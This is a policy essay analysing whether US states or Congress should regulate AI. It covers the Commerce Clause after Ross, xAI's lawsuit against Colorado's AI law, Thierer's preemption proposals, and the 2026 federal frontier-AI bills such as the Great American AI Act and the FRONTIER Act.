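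The Supreme Court narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, wherever they were raised. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Court upheld the law by five votes to four, rejecting the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because of its effects in other states. Justice Neil Gorsuch and two colleagues also wanted to stop using the Pike test in such cases because they thought judges had no way to weigh economic costs against moral benefits, but most of the justices kept the test.

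Ross also gave challengers a possible argument. In a footnote, Gorsuch distinguished laws that merely have effects in other states from laws that "directly regulated out-of-state transactions" by people with no connection to the regulating state.

SB 53, which requires developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, is a useful test case. It doesn't discriminate against out-of-state companies. Many of the companies it covers are in California, so the state is largely regulating its own industry. The Ross footnote is also unlikely to apply, because a developer with its headquarters or customers in California clearly has a connection to the state. A publication rule affects a developer's conduct nationwide, but after Ross that isn't enough to make the law invalid.

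This leaves the Pike test, which weighs the law's burdens against its benefits. Developers must pay to write the framework, keep it up to date and report incidents, but they can use the same framework in every state and need not build a separate model for California. The public and the state learn about dangers that could be very large but that nobody can measure well. A judge would have difficulty calling the costs "clearly excessive", so SB 53 would probably survive.

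The answer could change if a dozen states required incompatible frameworks, or if a state went beyond disclosure. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that New York's RAISE bill, as it stood in September 2025, would have barred developers from releasing in the state any model that posed an "unreasonable" risk. A ban on release burdens a developer far more than a duty to publish, so that provision would have given a challenger a better case, even though it covered only releases in New York.

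R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* tries to distinguish *Ross* under the heading "AI Is Not Pencils or Pork Bellies", arguing that AI is much more closely connected to interstate commerce than older products are. But almost all pork sold in California already came from other states, and the Supreme Court still rejected the challenge to California's pork law.

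Others who worry about state overreach expect less from the courts. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) concludes that Ross weakened a key constitutional check and that Congress and the executive must therefore act. The Cato Institute's *The Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a new legal theory partly because Ross narrowed the old one. This reading of Ross supports Thierer's argument that Congress should not wait for judges, but it weakens his suggestion that the state laws may be unconstitutional. If California may lawfully pass SB 53, whether Congress should override it is a question of policy.

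### The Colorado lawsuit

The first major test of these arguments against a broad state AI law began on 9 April 2026, when xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the state's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), xAI argued that the law violated free speech by forcing it to change Grok's answers and make disclosures, that key terms were too vague, and that an exemption for programmes promoting diversity denied equal protection. xAI also made both kinds of Commerce Clause argument, claiming that Colorado was regulating conduct in other states and that the law failed the Pike test.

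The argument about other states relied on a question Ross had left open. In its complaint, xAI (2026) pointed out that the law protected Colorado residents even when they were outside Colorado. xAI said it could be liable under Colorado law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, if a clinic in another state used Grok to make a medical decision about a visiting Coloradan, even if the company running the clinic had no offices in Colorado. It also cited the Tenth Amendment, arguing that if every state is sovereign, one state cannot govern conduct in another. Kevin Frazier, Thierer's co-author, had already written about the constitutional limits on such laws in *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, published in The Regulatory Review.

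The clinic example is the best argument here for Thierer's side because it concerns a transaction outside Colorado, not just a cost that spreads outside the state. But the law applied only to developers doing business in Colorado, while the Ross footnote concerns people with no connection to the state. A court could also have read the law more narrowly to avoid the problem.

On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on xAI's side. Its own complaint relied only on equal protection, even though Trump had objected in his December order that state AI laws reach beyond state borders. The omission may not mean that government lawyers doubted the Commerce Clause argument, because they intervened under a civil rights statute meant for equal protection cases.

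Three days later, by agreement between the parties, Magistrate Judge Chung barred Weiser from enforcing the law, or any replacement passed in that legislative session, until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction (*Minute Order*, 2026). xAI must make that request within 28 days of Colorado adopting final rules. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), enforcement was paused because legislators were likely to replace the law.

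They did so within weeks, and Polis signed SB 26-189 on 14 May. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) reports that the new law drops the duty of care, the impact assessments and the risk-management programmes. The 2024 law never took effect. The new one is due to start on 1 January 2027, but Weiser's office was still working from an interim draft of the rules on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. Weiser had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

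The stay covers the new law too, so it could take effect in January without Weiser being able to enforce it. EPIC, a privacy group that supports state regulation, suggests in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the changes may make some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant.

xAI's other cases have gone badly so far, but they say little about the Commerce Clause. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that in September 2026 a federal court refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that create fake nude images. xAI had made only a free-speech claim in that case, and it lost mainly because it sued too late and had not shown irreparable harm.

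### Whether Congress should preempt

Thierer's policy argument rests largely on history. He says Congress protected the young internet from the states, and American companies came to lead the world. His main examples are the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at other technologies, including aviation, food labelling, car emissions and nuclear power, and found that Congress seldom overrides state law without replacing it with a federal rule.

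The 1996 act mostly fits their finding. Congress stopped states from keeping new telephone companies out of the market, but it also required established companies to connect rivals to their networks and had federal and state regulators enforce this. Section 230 of the act fits Thierer's argument better, because it protects websites from most liability under state law for what their users post, and Congress created no federal regulator to take over.

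The 1998 act is an exception, because Congress imposed no federal tax to replace the state taxes it banned. States could still charge their ordinary sales taxes on online purchases, much as Thierer would let them apply ordinary consumer-protection law to AI. But a state that cannot collect a tax loses money, while a state that cannot enforce a safety rule may leave the people it covered without protection.

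Thierer's complaint about California has a closer parallel in Vermont, which passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a bill replacing such state rules with a much weaker federal standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins think Congress should override a single state's rule only if it is badly designed and likely to become the national standard. In September 2025 they judged that Colorado's AI law was badly designed but unlikely to become the national standard. Colorado has since repealed it, which supports their view that Congress could wait.

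They agree with Thierer that the case for federal rules is strongest for the development of AI models, because development is a national business with large economies of scale and federal agencies have national security expertise that states lack. But they would displace state laws only as part of deciding what the federal rule should be, while Thierer is willing to displace them first. They also warn that federal control may not be light. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration both created uniform national rules, and critics accuse both of slowing innovation too much.

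State officials mainly object that preemption could leave a gap in the law. Hester and Marcus pointed out that the House moratorium would have blocked twenty states' laws on deepfakes in election campaigns without offering any alternative. They also feared for state privacy laws, because Congress had failed to pass its own after many years of discussion. EPIC counts 40 attorneys general, from both parties, among the moratorium's opponents.

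Republican officials had their own reasons to object to a broad moratorium, which would have threatened laws in their states as well as California's. Texas had just passed an AI law that bans the intentional use of AI to violate constitutional rights, and Tennessee had protected musicians from imitations of their voices. The Republican governors who opposed the moratorium were defending their states' power to pass such laws and did not necessarily want the same rules as California.

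Thierer replies with his distinction between federalism and "states' rights", and adds that states would keep responsibility for local matters such as policing, schools and elections. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks states may regulate AI however they like, but it shows only that Congress is allowed to act, which many of his opponents already accept.

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic state senator who introduced Colorado's 2024 law, is one of them. A month after it passed, he, Polis and Weiser said in a joint statement, quoted in xAI's complaint, that a state-by-state patchwork "poses significant challenges" for the technology sector. They said Colorado wanted to show Congress that states were interested in a national framework. In 2025 Rodriguez signed the open letter that Hester and Marcus turned into their article, because the moratorium would have overridden Colorado's law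 without providing that framework.

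## The national framework Thierer proposes and the safety objections

Thierer has proposed two ways for Congress to limit state AI laws: a learning period moratorium and express preemption. Rodriguez and other state officials wanted a federal framework before they gave up their own laws. Thierer says Congress can consider light federal rules at the same time, but he doesn't make them a condition of either measure.

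### How a moratorium would work

In his April 2025 filing, Thierer argued that a moratorium would give small firms and open-source developers time to grow before regulators reached them, and give policymakers time to find out which problems needed new laws.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, doubts the second reason. Bullock argues that if states cannot regulate, nobody can learn from experience which state rules are useful and which merely burden interstate commerce. This argument is stronger against the moratorium the House passed, which covered existing laws, than against Thierer's version, which aimed at new ones.

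Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, explained how the House version would have worked. It covered "automated decision systems", including statistical software whose scores or recommendations materially influence a human decision. States could still have enforced laws that mainly helped people deploy AI, as well as any requirement that applied in the same way to comparable systems without AI. The second exception would have protected general consumer and privacy law.

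For example, a state with a privacy law covering every business that holds personal data could have kept enforcing it against AI companies. But if the state had amended the law to require impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could have blocked the amendment.

Frazier and Thierer advised states to write laws that didn't single out AI. For example, a state could strengthen its discrimination rules for all automated systems used in lending instead of passing a law on AI discrimination in loan applications. Such rules might still have been blocked, because the moratorium also covered automated decision systems, including those that rely on ordinary statistics. A law that also applied to human loan officers would have been safer.

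### The September 2025 design

In his September 2025 testimony, Thierer set out what Congress should do if it chose express preemption. Congress would first override state rules on frontier models and the companies that build them. He argued that such rules burden the country more than they benefit the state, and that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified intelligence available to federal officials. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would oversee the safety and security of frontier models. He added that Congress "can" give them more authority and money.

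Congress would also override state laws that require audits or impact assessments to check AI systems for bias. If such checks are to be required before harm occurs, Thierer wants the federal government to impose them under existing civil rights law.

For subjects that Congress left open to the states, such as child safety, NIST and CAISI would run a standing working group of federal and state officials, which could develop common definitions for state laws. This is Thierer's remedy for the conflicting definitions he complains about, but he doesn't say states would have to adopt the group's work. He also suggested that the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department might investigate new state AI laws that harm competition.

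States would keep their generally applicable laws, including those on consumer protection, discrimination and data security. They would also keep control over the use of AI in policing, schools and elections. Thierer encourages them to pass right-to-compute laws like Montana's and to set up "sandboxes", in which companies in regulated industries can test products under relaxed rules.

He is much less specific about new federal safety rules. In his testimony, he mentions transparency requirements and "tailored liability rules" as possibilities but doesn't say what either would contain. He also asks for a strict cost-benefit analysis of any federal policy.

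He has been clearer about the federal rules he would reject. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to pause AI development indefinitely, create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. Thierer and his colleague Nicholas Thielman called this kind of thinking "authoritarian" in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

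### Development and use

Thierer proposes that, as a general rule, Congress should govern how companies develop AI and states should police how people use it. He allows that Congress might let states regulate some parts of development too. The table shows how his September proposal and the House moratorium would treat four kinds of state law.

| State law | Development or use | September 2025 design | House moratorium |
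|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier transparency law, such as California's SB 53 | Development | Overrides it | Would have blocked it |
| Colorado's original 2024 act on discrimination | Both | Overrides its impact assessments | Would have blocked it |
| Companion-chatbot law requiring warnings and self-harm protocols | Mostly use | Leaves it to the states, with help from the working group | Would probably have blocked it |
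| Deepfake law punishing people who distribute fake images | Use | Leaves it to the states | Would probably have blocked it, unless it treated other fakes alike |

The two routes therefore differ most on chatbots and deepfakes. The moratorium's test was whether a law singled out AI, even if the law dealt only with how AI is used. The September design names two kinds of law and leaves most others alone.

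Colorado's original act doesn't fit the division between development and use. An employer that buys hiring software is using AI, not developing it, yet the act would have required the employer to assess the software's effects. Thierer objects because the duty applies before anyone has suffered harm. His objection here relies on a different distinction, between rules that apply in advance and penalties that apply afterwards.

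Chatbot laws are also difficult because they can regulate use, development or both. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) discusses them in connection with a bill that draws a similar line. A rule about how a company offers a chatbot to the public is fairly clearly about use, but a state rule that requires the company to change how it trains or tests the model before release is at least partly about development. A company might be able to meet a self-harm rule by adding a filter to a finished chatbot, or it might have to retrain the model.

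Some deepfake laws also regulate AI development. Texas, for example, forbids people to build AI systems in order to make illegal deepfakes or sexual images of children. A strict ban on state rules about AI development would override that provision, even though the provision is meant to prevent a harmful use.

### Safety objections and Thierer's replies

Preemption could remove the only binding safety rules on frontier AI developers before Congress has written any of its own. When the House passed its moratorium in May 2025, this objection mostly concerned future state laws. It is more serious now that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI.

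Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the largest frontier developers, opposed the House's ten-year moratorium in a 2025 op-ed. Weinberg quotes him in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* as calling it "far too blunt an instrument". Amodei's opposition is more telling because his company stood to benefit from fewer state rules. But he was not criticizing the narrower design that Thierer presented that September.

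Most supporters of the moratorium said that Congress would write a federal framework later. Bullock thinks that preempting state laws first would make this less likely, because supporters of preemption would no longer need to offer safety rules in exchange for it.

Frazier and Thierer reply that under a moratorium, courts and agencies could still apply existing laws on consumer protection, civil rights and defective products, and federal agencies could still order recalls. This is a reasonable answer on fraud or discrimination, which those laws already cover, but a poor one on frontier safety, because none of the laws they list would require a developer to publish a safety plan or report a dangerous incident.

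To address frontier safety, Thierer mainly proposes federal oversight by NIST and CAISI. But NIST is not a regulator, so unless Congress gave CAISI new powers, it could test models and write standards but could not order developers to follow them. Thierer is open to giving CAISI more authority, but R Street's 2024 plan would have blocked any new general-purpose AI regulator and any licensing scheme, so it is unclear how much he would accept.

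The federal government has already acted forcefully without a new law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says that in practice Anthropic had to withdraw the model from everyone. Bullock sees this as a reason for Congress to create a proper process, since the company got no due process and the legal basis was questionable. The episode also gives reason to doubt Thierer's hope that national control will be light.

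Thierer relies on liability after the fact for many other harms, but it is badly suited to catastrophes. A court can award lost wages to someone who loses a job because of biased software. But if someone used an AI model to help kill thousands of people, no award could undo the deaths, and the damages might exceed everything the developer owned. The threat of a lawsuit would still encourage some care, but that threat is limited by how much the developer has to lose. This is a good reason to require developers to assess catastrophic risks in advance, as the three state frontier laws do.

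Thierer's general philosophy leaves some room for such rules, because he accepts intervention against a concrete, near-term threat. The disagreement is about whether frontier models pose one. Trahan said she decided to back a federal bill after Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, a model with greater hacking abilities than any earlier one.

Bullock proposes gradual preemption instead. He says the federal government would ideally be the main regulator of frontier development, a goal close to Thierer's. But he would have Congress override state laws one narrow category at a time, and only after deciding what federal policy should be. For example, if Congress required frontier developers to be transparent and protected whistleblowers, it could override state laws on those two subjects and leave the rest alone.

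Bullock compares AI to electricity. Nobody in the first years of electric power could have known which rules the federal government should set and which the states should, and the two divided the work over decades. He therefore suggests that preemption of a given category might last two years, after which Congress could reconsider it. He concedes that some bad state laws would take effect in the meantime.

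Thierer's September design goes part of the way towards this, since it names two kinds of state law instead of covering all of them. But it sets no end date, and the preemption doesn't depend on Congress adopting a federal rule on the same subject.

### The Great American AI Act

The draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 came closer to Bullock's kind of exchange. The 269-page Great American AI Act had the backing of three Republicans and three Democrats, Roll Call reported. It would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In return, frontier developers would take on federal duties modelled largely on the state laws being preempted.

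According to the Future of Privacy Forum, those duties would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company would have to report a critical safety incident to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers would also have to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed outside auditor, first within a year and then every six months. Fines could reach $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately.

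The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST, authorise $100 million a year for it and let it write binding rules for auditors. This would largely address the complaint that federal testers have no authority, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen to a developer whose auditor judged its precautions inadequate.

The draft and Thierer's September design would both move frontier rules to the federal level and keep generally applicable law in place. Thierer treats new federal safety duties as something for Congress to consider in return, while the draft includes them in the same bill. Its audits would take place twice a year, more often than the yearly inspections that he and Frazier criticized in New York's bill, though their main worry then was duplication between states. The draft's preemption would also expire and doesn't name bias audits as a separate target.

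It is uncertain how much state law the draft would override. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including training it and deciding whether it is safe to release, and leaves states free to regulate "post-deployment activities". Some commentators think it would therefore affect only the three state frontier AI laws.

Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly. His best evidence is National Meat Association v. Harris, a case about a federal law that stopped states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that had been treated inhumanely, and argued that it was regulating sales. The Supreme Court struck the ban down because it in effect dictated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a chatbot law that a company could realistically obey only by retraining its model might count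 as regulating development. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly override parts of Texas's AI law and Colorado's new law on automated decisions, and might override chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

He calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He worries most that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as AI becomes more capable. He would support a version that overrode state laws only on the subjects its federal safety rules cover.

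Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, rejected the draft outright. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), the group's policy counsel, J.B. Branch, complained that Congress was taking away the states' tools while promising safeguards "eventually", and that the draft did nothing about discrimination, fraud or AI companions. The first complaint fits the 2025 moratorium better than this draft, which contains specific duties and penalties, although its audit system would not work without new regulations. The draft's exemptions for general law and for rules on use partly answer the second complaint, but only if courts read the preemption clause narrowly.

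The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that groups from industry, labour and civil society had all come out against the draft.

### Preemption in exchange for online-safety bills

That month Thierer criticized a different bargain, in which the White House reportedly offered some preemption to technology companies that supported online-safety bills. He and Withrow rejected it on 11 June in the R Street Institute's *AI Preemption in Exchange for Unconstitutional Online Safety Bills is a Bad Deal* (2026).

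Thierer and Withrow objected to three bills in particular. The Kids Online Safety Act would give online platforms a duty of care towards minors, which the two think would force platforms to remove lawful speech about subjects such as anxiety and depression. The App Store Accountability Act would require app stores to check every mobile user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor could download an app. The NO FAKES Act would restrict digital imitations of people's voices and likenesses.

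They also expected little preemption in return. Their "Swiss cheese" warning was that states could keep adding AI rules while Congress put new federal minimum standards on top, leaving companies with more rules to follow than before. This was a prediction, because the White House had not yet released details of the deal's AI part. The essay is about that deal and does not assess the Great American AI Act.

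### The bills of December 2026

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a successor to the June draft, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Its sponsors said in a summary that it would set uniform national standards for audits and incident reporting and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that by mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor.

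After the midterms, the leading proposals moved away from preemption. On 4 December the newsletter Transformer compared three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported that none of the three would override stronger state laws and called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan said they were still talking.

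All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing R Street's 2024 moratorium was meant to prevent.

The SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, goes furthest of the three bills. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, let CAISI limit how fast a developer increases its models' capabilities, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed any of the three as written, frontier developers would answer to a new federal regulator and still have to obey any stricter state law.
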